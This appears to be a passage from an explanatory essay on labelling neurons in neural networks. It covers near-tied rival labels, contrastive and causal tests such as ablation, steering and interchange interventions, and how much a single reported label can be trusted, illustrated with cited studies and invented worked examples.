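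The generator may also fail to separate the concepts. Suppose a researcher wants pictures of beds outside bedrooms to compare the labels "bed" and "bedroom", but three in ten look like bedrooms. With the same firing rates as in the X-ray example, "bedroom" now predicts firing on 31% of these pictures, up from 10%. If the neuron fired on seven of ten pictures, the result would favour "bed" by only about 19 to 1, compared with 23,000 to 1 if none of the pictures looked like bedrooms. It is therefore worth having someone check which labels fit each picture before anyone looks at the activations.

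Natural inputs can't separate some pairs of concepts. All living birds have feathers and no other living animals do, so ordinary photographs almost never distinguish "bird" from "animal with feathers". An image generator could draw a feathered cat. If the neuron fired, that would count against "bird" as a complete description, but the network was probably never trained on such an image, so its response may not tell us much about how the neuron normally works. The choice between these two labels hardly matters for predicting activations on ordinary photographs. It does matter if the network will be given pictures of costumes, cartoons or images designed to fool it, and those are then the inputs to test.

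## Can intervening on the network decide between them?

Whereas a contrastive test changes the input and measures the neuron, a *causal test* changes the neuron's value inside the network and checks whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. A causal test can show whether the network uses the neuron and for what, which measuring activations can't do, but choosing between two labels sometimes requires other evidence.

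### What makes a neuron fire and what its firing does

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Raising its activation makes the model more likely to write about war. A label based on the inputs would mention business, and one based on the outputs would mention war. The labels are compatible because one describes what activates the feature and the other describes its effect on the output. Together they suggest that the feature promotes "war" where the word means competition, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

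What activates a neuron can differ from the effect the neuron has, because separate weights determine each. In the language models that Avrahamy and colleagues studied, each neuron has two sets of weights that determine its activation and a third that determines what it adds to the model's internal state. The three sets need not relate to the same concept. A neuron can also respond reliably to a property that the rest of the network doesn't use. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish between information that a neuron encodes and information that the model uses.

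### Four ways to change a neuron

- *Zero ablation* sets the neuron to zero and runs the rest of the network as usual.
- *Mean ablation* replaces the neuron's value with its average over other inputs. This removes whatever is particular to the current input but keeps any constant contribution.
- *Steering* raises the neuron, either by multiplying its value or by holding it at a high level, usually while a language model writes text. The researcher then checks whether the text contains more of the concept.
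- An *interchange intervention* gives the neuron the value that it has on another input.

An interchange intervention takes two runs. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which a language model should continue with "2024":

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's value.
2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but substitute the recorded value at the neuron.
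3. Read the answer. If it is "2001", the neuron's value carried the year. If it is still "2024", the swap made no difference. Any other answer suggests that the swap disturbed the calculation without transferring the year.

When the other input is an arbitrary one, researchers call the same procedure *resampling*.

### What two labels predict

Suppose a neuron in a language model fires on "nurses", "teachers" and "soldiers". Most of the words that activate it are plural and refer to people, so the labels "plural nouns" and "words for people" fit almost equally well.

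Neither label mentions the model's output, so to get a prediction from one, the researcher has to assume that later layers use the neuron's value as information about the property in the label. Whether a noun is plural affects the choice between "is" and "are", and whether it refers to a person affects the choice between "who" and "which".

| Intervention | Output | If "plural nouns" is right | If "words for people" is right |
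|---|---|---|---|
| Set the neuron to zero at "nurses" in "The nurses" | "is" or "are" | shifts towards "is" | no change |
| Set it to zero at "nurses" in "We thanked the nurses," | "who" or "which" | no change | shifts towards "which" |
| Raise it at "tree" in "The tree" | "is" or "are" | shifts towards "are" | no change |
| Swap its value on "The nurse" into "The nurses" | "is" or "are" | shifts towards "is" | no change |
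| Raise it after "I think" and let the model write | content of the text | more plural nouns | more people |

The last intervention may decide nothing. If the model starts writing about doctors and their patients, both labels have predicted it correctly.

The X-ray neuron has the same problem. Suppose setting it to zero makes the network less likely to diagnose pneumonia. This would fit the label "lung opacity", because an opacity can be a sign of pneumonia. It would also fit "hospital markings" if the hospital with those markings supplied many of the pneumonia cases in the training images and the network learned to use the markings as a shortcut. The researcher would learn that the network uses the neuron, but not which label is right, so they would still need a contrastive test.

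We can't tell many of the near-tied formulas apart by intervening on the network. The two formulas for the neuron that responds to houses and roofs differ only on two rare scenes, and changing the neuron's value doesn't reveal which of these scenes would activate it.

### Testing GPT-4's labels

In 2023, Huang and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on the natural-language labels that GPT-4 had written for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Both models are now old, but the study tested the same labels by both observation and intervention.

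For the observational test, the researchers drew 300 neurons at random from the top 0.6% of all neurons, about 1,700, whose labels had scored at least 0.8. They built two sets of sentences for each neuron. First, they used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one in a sentence, so the neuron should fire on all of them. Second, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to check whether each one fit the label. Any activation above zero counted as firing.

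Average precision was 0.64, meaning that the neurons did not activate on about a third of the words that fit their labels. Average recall was 0.50, so half of the words that activated them didn't fit. The average F1 was 0.56, against zero when the researchers paired labels with random neurons. The labels are much better than chance, but they are poor predictors of when a neuron activates, even though they were the best available by the original score. Among these 300 neurons, a higher original score did not go with a higher F1. This is less surprising given that all the original scores lay between 0.8 and 1.

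Some of the errors suggest a better label. One neuron's label was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers replaced each adjective with its opposite, so that "a trivial event in history" became "a momentous event in history", and the neuron activated about as strongly. A label about the size or importance of a change would fit both sets. The researchers also inspected by hand 100 labels that missed some cases, and at least six of these missed the opposite of the concept they named. Another neuron, labelled "days of the week", also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and tended not to fire on days without "on" before them.

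For the intervention test, the researchers wrote tasks that depend on a concept and that GPT-2 XL answers correctly. For locations, one task was to complete "The capital of Canada is". They paired each prompt with another of the same kind, swapped in activations from the second, and checked whether the answer changed to match it. Each task had 256 pairs. They swapped groups of neurons in each layer, from the top 1% to all of them, and chose the groups in three ways:

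- at random
- by the score of the GPT-4 label, for labels about the concept
- by how closely a neuron's activation followed the relevant words in the test prompts

The groups chosen by GPT-4's labels changed the answers about as often as random groups did, except on numbers, where they did better. Groups chosen by activation did much better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations followed the words most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way.

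Huang and colleagues conclude that someone who used these labels to choose which neurons to edit would do about as well by choosing at random. The results support that conclusion, but they don't show that the labels are wrong. Both prompts in a pair fit the label, such as two prompts that each name a country. A swap can succeed only if the neurons' values differ between Canada and France in a way that identifies the country. A neuron that fires equally for every country would fit the label "countries" and still fail this test. To test that neuron fairly, a researcher would need to swap values between a prompt that names a country and one that doesn't. The study also doesn't compare two labels for one neuron, so it shows how badly a label can fail a causal test but not how such a test would settle a tie.

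### Labels made from the output

If labels based on activating inputs predict effects poorly, we can base the label on the effects instead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways to do this. *VocabProj* uses the model's output matrix, as ROTATE does, to list the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses most, and has a language model summarise the list. *TokenChange* raises the feature's activation on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. Both take much less computation than searching a large body of text for activating excerpts.

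They compared these labels with ordinary ones, written from the most activating excerpts, on two tests:

- *Input test*: a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the first five have a higher average activation.
- *Output test*: the researchers raise the feature while the model continues prompts such as "I think", and do the same for two random features. A language model that sees only the label and the three sets of texts has to pick the set that matches. A guess would be right a third of the time.

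The ordinary labels did better than the VocabProj and TokenChange labels on the input test but worse on the output test. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 85.6% of the ordinary labels passed the input test, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. For one group of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, 49.2% of the ordinary labels passed the output test, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange. Combining the methods generally gave the best results on both tests.

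Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the ordinary label with the VocabProj label by hand for 100 SAE features:

| Relation between the two labels | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| The output label is a more general version | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

The two labels differed for 59 of the 100 features, but a reader could see how most of these pairs fit together. In one of the combined cases, the input label was about political events and milestones, and the output label was about days, weeks and months.

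The comparison included only labels that had passed both tests, so the share of unrelated labels among all features could well be higher. For 13 features, two labels with no clear relation to each other had both passed. For one of these features, the input label was about notable places, organisations and events, and the output label was about self-reflection and purpose. Passing both tests therefore can't establish that a label is the right one. The input test requires only a higher average on five sentences than on five others, and a useless label passes the output test a third of the time.

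Output labels can at least suggest new inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 SAE features with no known activating input and built prompts from the tokens each feature promotes or suppresses. This activated 62% of the features trained on the model's running internal state and 9% of those trained on the output of a layer's neurons. A single token after the start-of-text marker was usually enough. If two labels tie because the probing dataset has no input that separates them, tokens found this way are a sensible place to start looking for one.

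Steering experiments also support distinguishing what activates a feature from what the feature does to the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each SAE feature an input score for how well the tokens it promotes match what activates it, and an output score for how well those tokens match its effect on the text the model writes. Features with high output scores were much more effective for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. Someone who chose a feature by reading its activating excerpts could therefore easily choose one that has little effect on the output.

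*FADE* brings both sides into one evaluation with four scores. *Clarity* measures whether text written from the label activates the feature more than ordinary text does. *Responsiveness* measures whether natural excerpts that contain the concept activate the feature more than others, and *purity* measures whether strong activations occur only with the concept. *Faithfulness* is the causal score. The researchers set the feature to several different strengths, and a language model judges what share of the resulting texts contains the concept:

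faithfulness = (highest share − share at zero) / (1 − share at zero)

If 10% of the texts contain the concept when the feature is set to zero, and 25% do at the most effective strength, the score is 0.15/0.90, or 0.17. This is about the average for the SAE features of Gemma 2 2B. The average for the model's neurons was between 0.009 and 0.025, depending on the layer, although their clarity in one layer was 0.67, higher than the 0.57 for SAE features. A neuron's label could therefore predict its activations fairly well but give almost no information about its effect on the text.

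Part of the gap between neurons and SAE features may come from the method. The researchers multiplied each neuron's existing value, which has little effect where that value is close to zero, but scaled SAE features from the highest activation in their data. They acknowledge that the score also misses neurons that suppress a concept.

Labels based only on the tokens that a feature promotes scored 0.29 on faithfulness and 0.38 on clarity, while labels based on activations scored 0.21 and 0.57. A researcher who wants to steer the model should prefer the token-based labels, and one who wants to know when a feature will fire should prefer the activation-based labels.

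### Why no effect proves little

Suppose the researcher sets the neuron to zero in the nurses example, and the model still continues "The nurses" with "are". That isn't a reason to reject "plural nouns", because other neurons may carry the same information. If the model outputs "are" whenever neuron A or neuron B is active, setting one of them to zero changes nothing while the other is active. Only setting both to zero would show that the model depends on them.

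Huang and colleagues' results suggest that such sharing is common. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the activations of 16 neurons, whether a word fits a label. The average F1 was 0.73 with the 16 neurons whose labels were most similar to that label, and 0.69 with 16 random neurons from a layer. Information about most concepts is evidently available in many places, so the model may work without any one of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also discusses the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for one that a researcher has removed.

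A visible effect from setting a neuron to zero can also mislead, because the neuron may never be zero in normal use. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* describes 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model tested on two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting all 12 to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased questions and ten new ones. A researcher could easily have concluded from this that the 12 neurons store facts about capitals.

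But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions made no difference either. Their values were nearly the same on every question, typically 2.53 in size with a deviation of 0.12. Setting them to zero removed a constant signal that the model relies on, with no sign that it contained anything about Paris or Stockholm. Swapping in values from other questions can reveal this, but comparing with random neurons can't.

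Interchange interventions avoid giving a single neuron an impossible value, but they can still create combinations of values that never occur. In the same paper, three small language models answered riddles that need two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Giving 12 neurons the values they had on the question about the first step made the models prefer "Simba" to "Scar", and similar swaps worked for 28 of 32 riddles. Swapping the values of random neurons never had this effect. But giving the neurons values from an unrelated riddle also removed most of the preference for the right answer, so part of the effect came from disrupting the second step rather than from transferring the answer to the first.

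For 17 of the 28 riddles, two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each change the answer. So even a successful intervention with good controls doesn't show that the neurons it targeted are the ones responsible.

### Can several explanations pass every causal test?

Méloux and colleagues used their small networks to test whether enough interventions would leave only one explanation. Their main example is a network that computes whether exactly one of its two inputs is true, and they searched it for explanations in two ways.

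In the first search, the researchers began by listing every subnetwork and keeping those that compute the right answer on their own. They then assigned each neuron in each of these subnetworks a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations given the operations already assigned to the neurons that feed it.

The second search started with an algorithm, such as one that computes "at least one" and "not both" and then checks that both hold. The researchers looked for neurons that could carry these intermediate steps and tested them with interchange interventions, which replace neurons' activations on one input with their activations on another. An assignment of steps to neurons passed only if, after every swap, the network's output matched the algorithm's answer after the corresponding swap.

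The first search found 85 subnetworks with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 interpretations in total. For the second search, Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms by hand. Both passed, with a total of 159 different assignments to neurons.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations in the first search rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of assignments in the second rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid assignment, and none had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the numbers, up to about four tasks. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that performed their part of the task perfectly.

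Only the second search used interchange interventions, so the explanations in the largest counts did not have to pass a strict causal test. An appendix gives the full results of both searches for one network of the same size. The first search found 114,230 interpretations. The second tested 56 formulas and found four that fit, with 12 assignments in all. The second search also allowed fewer logical operations, which explains some of the difference, but the interventions probably ruled out many interpretations.

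Some of the remaining explanations are duplicates. Two of the four formulas, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are logically equivalent and use the same neurons, with the meanings of "on" and "off" reversed. Other differences go beyond wording. In the first formula, for instance, either of two neurons can carry "at least one".

The list of interpretations also contains a kind of tie we have already met. In one subnetwork, the first neuron stands for "not both inputs are true" and the second for "neither input is true". They feed a third neuron, which could stand for "the first or the second" or just "the first". These two interpretations would differ only if the second neuron were on and the first were off. No input can produce this state, because if neither input is true, "not both" also holds. The ball pit in a dining room was a missing case too, but this one is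 impossible. A researcher could force it by taking the two neurons' values from different inputs, but the network never works in that state, so the result would matter little for understanding its normal behaviour.

A different threshold gives the third neuron another meaning, "the first but not the second". The two readings disagree on ordinary inputs about whether the neuron is on. Similarly, changing the firing threshold can change whether "violin" or "string instrument" is the better label.

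### From small algorithms to single labels

These examples apply to single neurons better than the counts do. The counts mostly concern which parts of a network to include and how they work together, and a neuron can have one clear label even if it belongs to thousands of valid subnetworks. The small networks also have only two inputs, each true or false, so only four cases could separate one operation from another. A language model receives far more varied inputs, which can rule out more labels, but it also has far more possible labels and far more neurons that could carry the same information. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale needs to show why.

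One response they suggest is to stop requiring a unique explanation and ask whether an explanation is useful for a stated purpose, such as predicting or controlling the network. If uniqueness matters, choosing the simplest explanation won't be enough, because simplicity did not single one out in their experiments. They recommend stricter causal criteria that account for every state of the network and justify leaving any part out. They also recommend testing an explanation against several criteria instead of optimising one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that researchers can restrict which explanations they allow when too many fit the data, but need more targeted interventions when several mechanisms can each produce the behaviour.

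Later studies disagree about how much the multiplicity matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that it persists in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the inputs varied but the task stayed the same, the search returned different subnetworks that were functionally interchangeable, somewhat like one formula written in several ways. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven choices in the analysis and found subnetworks that were not interchangeable, which means that a researcher's choice of method can change the content of the explanation. Neither result concerns the label of a single neuron, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* leaves open whether explanations built from features have the same problem.

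## When can a single reported label be trusted?

Whether a single label can be trusted depends on what the reader will do with it. Someone looking for neurons that respond to houses loses nothing if the formula excludes outdoor garages when it should have excluded manufactured homes. A doctor at a new hospital who relies on the label "lung opacity" may be badly misled if the neuron actually responds to hospital markings.

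### Three claims that one label can make

A researcher who publishes a label may be claiming any of three things:

- *The label fits well.* It holds in many of the places where the neuron fires and in few others. A good score on the probing dataset is enough to support this.
- *The label fits better than its rivals.* This also requires the rivals' scores, and a gap large enough to survive a new sample.
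- *The label states what the neuron computes.* It would still predict the neuron's activation on inputs where its rivals fail. If a rival holds in nearly the same places throughout the dataset, no score on that dataset can establish this.

It is easy to go from saying that a label fits a neuron to treating it as *the* explanation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists a similar mistake among the common gaps in interpretability research. Researchers find a circuit, or subnetwork, whose output matches some behaviour, and then describe it as *the* circuit that causes the behaviour, although other circuits would generally match it too.

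La Rosa and Gilpin call the formulas from their optimal search the ground truth that beam search approximates. They also explain that "optimal" means only the highest score in a search problem. A score lead of 0.0001 is no reason to think that garages matter to the neuron that responds to houses and roofs.

Even a label that outperforms its rivals on every contrastive test is not a full mechanistic explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require such an explanation to trace the steps from cause to effect without gaps. "Curly dense coat" may correctly describe when a neuron fires, but it doesn't explain how the earlier layers detect curls.

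### What each use requires

| Use | Harmless ties | Ties that matter | Evidence that a single label needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing neurons | rewordings, minor exclusions, slightly broader or narrower labels | labels about unrelated things | a score well above chance, and a varied sample of activating inputs |
| Predicting activations on similar data | labels that hold in nearly the same places | labels with equal scores that disagree in many places | precision and recall on a fresh sample |
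| Predicting activations on new data | labels that also agree on the new data | labels whose concepts occur together only in the old data | contrastive tests on inputs like the new ones |
| Editing or auditing a model | labels that predict the same activations and the same effects | labels that predict different effects, or different activations in cases that matter | contrastive tests, and causal tests that include side effects |

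Browsing is the least demanding use because the reader can inspect a neuron before relying on its label. The main risk is missing a neuron because the search term appears only in a rival label. Example pictures can also make a weak label look convincing. In their appendix, La Rosa and Gilpin show four pictures for each formula, chosen for the largest overlap between the formula and the neuron's firing, so both formulas in a near-tied pair come with pictures that fit. They present the pictures as context, not as a comparison, and note that a random sample of activating pictures would be harder to understand. But a random sample would be a better check on the label.

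A wrong label can be harmless if it is used only to predict activations on similar data. As long as the X-rays come from the same hospitals in the same proportions, "lung opacity" and "hospital markings" will predict nearly the same activations. When the data changes, the researcher has to settle only the ties that the change affects. Moving from photographs to cartoons affects the tie between "bird" and "animal with feathers", but perhaps not the one about manufactured homes.

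Someone editing a model can measure the effect of an edit directly, and should, because a label based on activating inputs may be a poor guide to the neuron's effect on the output. Auditing is harder because other people will rely on the result without repeating the work. *Explanation Multiplicity* focuses on this situation and examines the consequences of filing a non-unique explanation with a regulator instead of publishing it. The regulator sees one explanation and can't tell that an equally reasonable analysis would have produced a different one.

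Auditors often need to support negative claims too, for example that no neuron in a medical model responds to a patient's sex. A list of each neuron's top-scoring label is weak evidence for such a claim, because "sex" could score nearly as high as the top label on many neurons and never appear in the list.

### Does dependence on purpose make the choice arbitrary?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts and goals of the person who receives it. A radiologist may want "ground-glass opacity" where an engineer would want "hazy pale patch", and a crude intervention needs less detail than a guarantee about a model's performance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one also has to choose how to measure precision.

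This doesn't mean that any label will do. Take the invented neuron that fires at 100 locations, for which "bed" and "bedroom" tie at an IoU of 0.25. "Bed" has 100 extras and misses 50 firing locations, while "bedroom" has 180 extras and misses 30. If a missed location costs k times as much as an extra, the total costs are

bed: 100 + 50k

bedroom: 180 + 30k

"Bed" is the better label when k is below 4, and "bedroom" is better when k is above 4. The purpose determines k, and the neuron and the data then determine which label is better. At exactly 4, the labels are equally good for this purpose, so either can be used.

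Ayonrinde and Jaburi also limit what counts as a good explanation. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations over some set of data. They adopt three conditions for saying that activations represent a property: the activations carry information about the property, the network uses that information, and copying the activations into the network while it processes an input without the property can make it respond as if the property were present.

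These conditions exclude many labels but don't always leave just one. "Lung opacity" and "hospital markings" could both meet all three if the two features always occur together in the data.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue, borrowing from the philosophy of science, that an explanation which predicts a network's activations very well is probably close to the truth, because its success would otherwise be a miracle. Near-ties weaken this argument for labels, because if two labels with different meanings predict equally well, their success is no reason to believe one over the other.

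A more practical view is that a label only has to be useful. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* attributes a version of this view to Nanda and colleagues (2025), who recommend choosing test tasks on which success would mean progress towards the real goal. The paper replies that success on a test task supports a stronger conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the goal. Predicting activations at the old hospital doesn't rule these out, since "hospital markings" passes that test and could still fail at the new hospital. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that even if a network implements one true algorithm, as the opposite view holds, researchers can't claim to have found it until the evidence singles it out.

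The practical view works best when researchers state the purpose along with the label. Otherwise, someone may later use a label made for browsing to choose which neurons to edit. Méloux and colleagues note that stating the purpose also makes clear what to expect of an explanation.

### A fuller report, worked through for one neuron

Suppose a neuron in a scene-recognition network fires on 200 of 20,000 pictures, and the search allows formulas of up to two concepts. Five formulas score within 5% of the best one:

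| Formula | Hits | Extras | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| bicycle wheel OR umbrella | 130 | 105 | 0.426 |
| bicycle wheel OR Ferris wheel | 128 | 103 | 0.422 |
| bicycle OR umbrella | 130 | 110 | 0.419 |
| bicycle OR Ferris wheel | 128 | 108 | 0.416 |
| bicycle wheel OR fairground | 130 | 120 | 0.406 |

The usual report would contain only the first formula and perhaps its score. A fuller one would contain:

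- *The score, with precision and recall.* The first formula has an IoU of 0.426, a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.65.
- *The margin to the best rival with a different meaning.* "Bicycle OR umbrella" is nearly the same label as the winner, so the relevant rival is "bicycle wheel OR Ferris wheel". The margin is 0.004, less than 1% of the best score.
- *The near-optimal set, grouped by meaning.* Two formulas are about bicycles and umbrellas, and three are about bicycles and Ferris wheels or the fairgrounds where they stand.
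- *The overlap between the groups.* Both groups cover the same 80 pictures of bicycles. The 50 umbrella hits and the 48 Ferris wheel hits are all different pictures.
- *Stability under resampling.* The winner would come first in about 54 of 100 bootstrap runs, and "bicycle wheel OR Ferris wheel" in nearly all the others.
- *The results of contrastive and causal tests*, which the researcher has yet to run.

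Grouping labels by meaning takes some judgement. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) describes a method that can give a neuron several labels. If two labels have a CLIP similarity above 0.81, the method automatically keeps only the higher-ranked one. This removes near-synonyms with little effort, but similar phrases can still predict different activations, so it is safer to also compare which inputs each label applies to.

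Because the umbrella and Ferris wheel hits don't overlap, the researcher tries all three concepts together. "Bicycle wheel OR umbrella OR Ferris wheel" has 178 hits and 153 extras, which raises the IoU to 0.504. The neuron might have three roles, but the formula still misses 22 firing pictures, and these show spider webs, dartboards and halved lemons. This suggests that the neuron has one role, and responds to thin lines that spread out from a centre. Since the idea came from the old pictures, the researcher tests it on new ones, with 20 in each group:

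| New pictures | Neuron fires on |
|---|---|
| Bicycles with visible spokes | 18 |
| Bicycles with solid wheels | 1 |
| Open umbrellas with visible ribs | 17 |
| Closed umbrellas | 0 |
| Ferris wheels | 18 |
| Fairgrounds without a Ferris wheel | 2 |
| Spider webs | 16 |
| Plain plates | 1 |
| Fences | 2 |

All five formulas predict firing for bicycles with solid wheels, closed umbrellas, and fairground scenes without a Ferris wheel, and none predicts it for spider webs. Plates and fences show that neither a round outline nor a set of thin lines is enough by itself to make the neuron fire.

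For the causal test, the researcher takes 100 pictures that the network correctly recognises as amusement parks and replaces the neuron's value with its value on other pictures. This changes the network's answer in 14 cases, while doing the same to a random neuron changes it in one. On 100 pictures of bicycle shops, no answer changes, perhaps because other neurons carry enough information.

The researcher can now publish a supported statement: "This neuron fires where thin lines spread out from a centre, as in spoked wheels, open umbrellas and spider webs. It helps the network to recognise amusement parks. We have not tested whether the outline must be round." The statement is broader than any of the five formulas because it covers webs and lemons, but it leaves out closed umbrellas. Folding fans would be a good next test, because their lines spread from a point without forming a circle.

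The original labels are still useful. A browser should list the neuron under bicycles, umbrellas and Ferris wheels, since people are more likely to search for those than for spreading lines. Someone who has only the existing annotations can use the three-concept formula to predict activations on similar pictures, though nearly half of its predictions that the neuron will fire will be wrong.

### One label, several, or none

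The argument for reporting one short label is that people will read it. Five labels for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would come to more than 1.5 million labels. La Rosa and Gilpin say that long explanations would not help users, which is why researchers usually limit formulas to about three concepts. But when a short label is reported without its margin over the runner-up, readers can't tell whether it scored clearly higher or came first by chance.

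Returning every label within a tolerance would show this uncertainty. Yan and colleagues do a version of this by building sets of labels from bootstrap runs. La Rosa and Gilpin warn that this makes explanations harder to read. A list can also leave out how its labels are related. For one ResNet50 neuron, *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* gives labels about polka dots, metal textures and black-and-white textures. A reader can't tell whether the neuron responds only to a certain texture without colour, or to any one of the three.

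La Rosa and Gilpin prefer longer formulas with a looser rule for joining concepts. One advantage of a formula is that its operators show how the concepts are related. In the bicycle example, allowing a third concept combines the rival groups into one better label. But the new label still doesn't identify the spreading lines, because they aren't on the list of concepts. A longer formula can also include more terms that are based on only a few pictures. La Rosa and Gilpin say that before using new kinds of operator, researchers should show that networks can learn the relationships those operators express.

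The most radical option is to stop labeling whole neurons and label SAE features or parts of a neuron's weights instead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi support part of the case for this, since they hold that the variables that matter in a network's computation are generally not single neurons. But they also point out that using an SAE means assuming that features are sparse and correspond to directions. SAE features can also have near-tied labels, as the feature for Dart code does.

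These options conflict less if the report has two layers. A browser could first show one short label with its margin and the number of rival meanings, then show the full set of labels and test results when the reader clicks. When one label fits a neuron clearly better than the others, most readers would never need the second layer.

Whether people would make better predictions with this extra information is an open question. There seems to be no published user study that compares one label with several for the same neuron, and the nearest studies ask something else:

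- Ramaswamy and colleagues showed 125 people explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or with example pictures, and asked which balance of simplicity and correctness they preferred. The concepts were parts of a single explanation for a model's prediction, not rival labels.
- In their survey on labels from custom concept lists, La Rosa and Gilpin asked people whether a label had the right level of detail for the highlighted regions. The competing methods labelled different neurons, so nobody compared two labels for one neuron.
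- *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recruited 21 people for a study of two SAE features, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water. Participants named each feature from five strongly activating pictures, then predicted its activation in 16 parts of each of ten pictures.

The last design would be easy to adapt. One group could see the winning label, another could see the winner and its closest rivals, and a third could see a tested statement like the one about spreading lines. All three groups would then predict the neuron's activations on familiar pictures and on pictures where the labels disagree. The researchers should record how long each group takes, since reading time is the main objection to showing more than one label.
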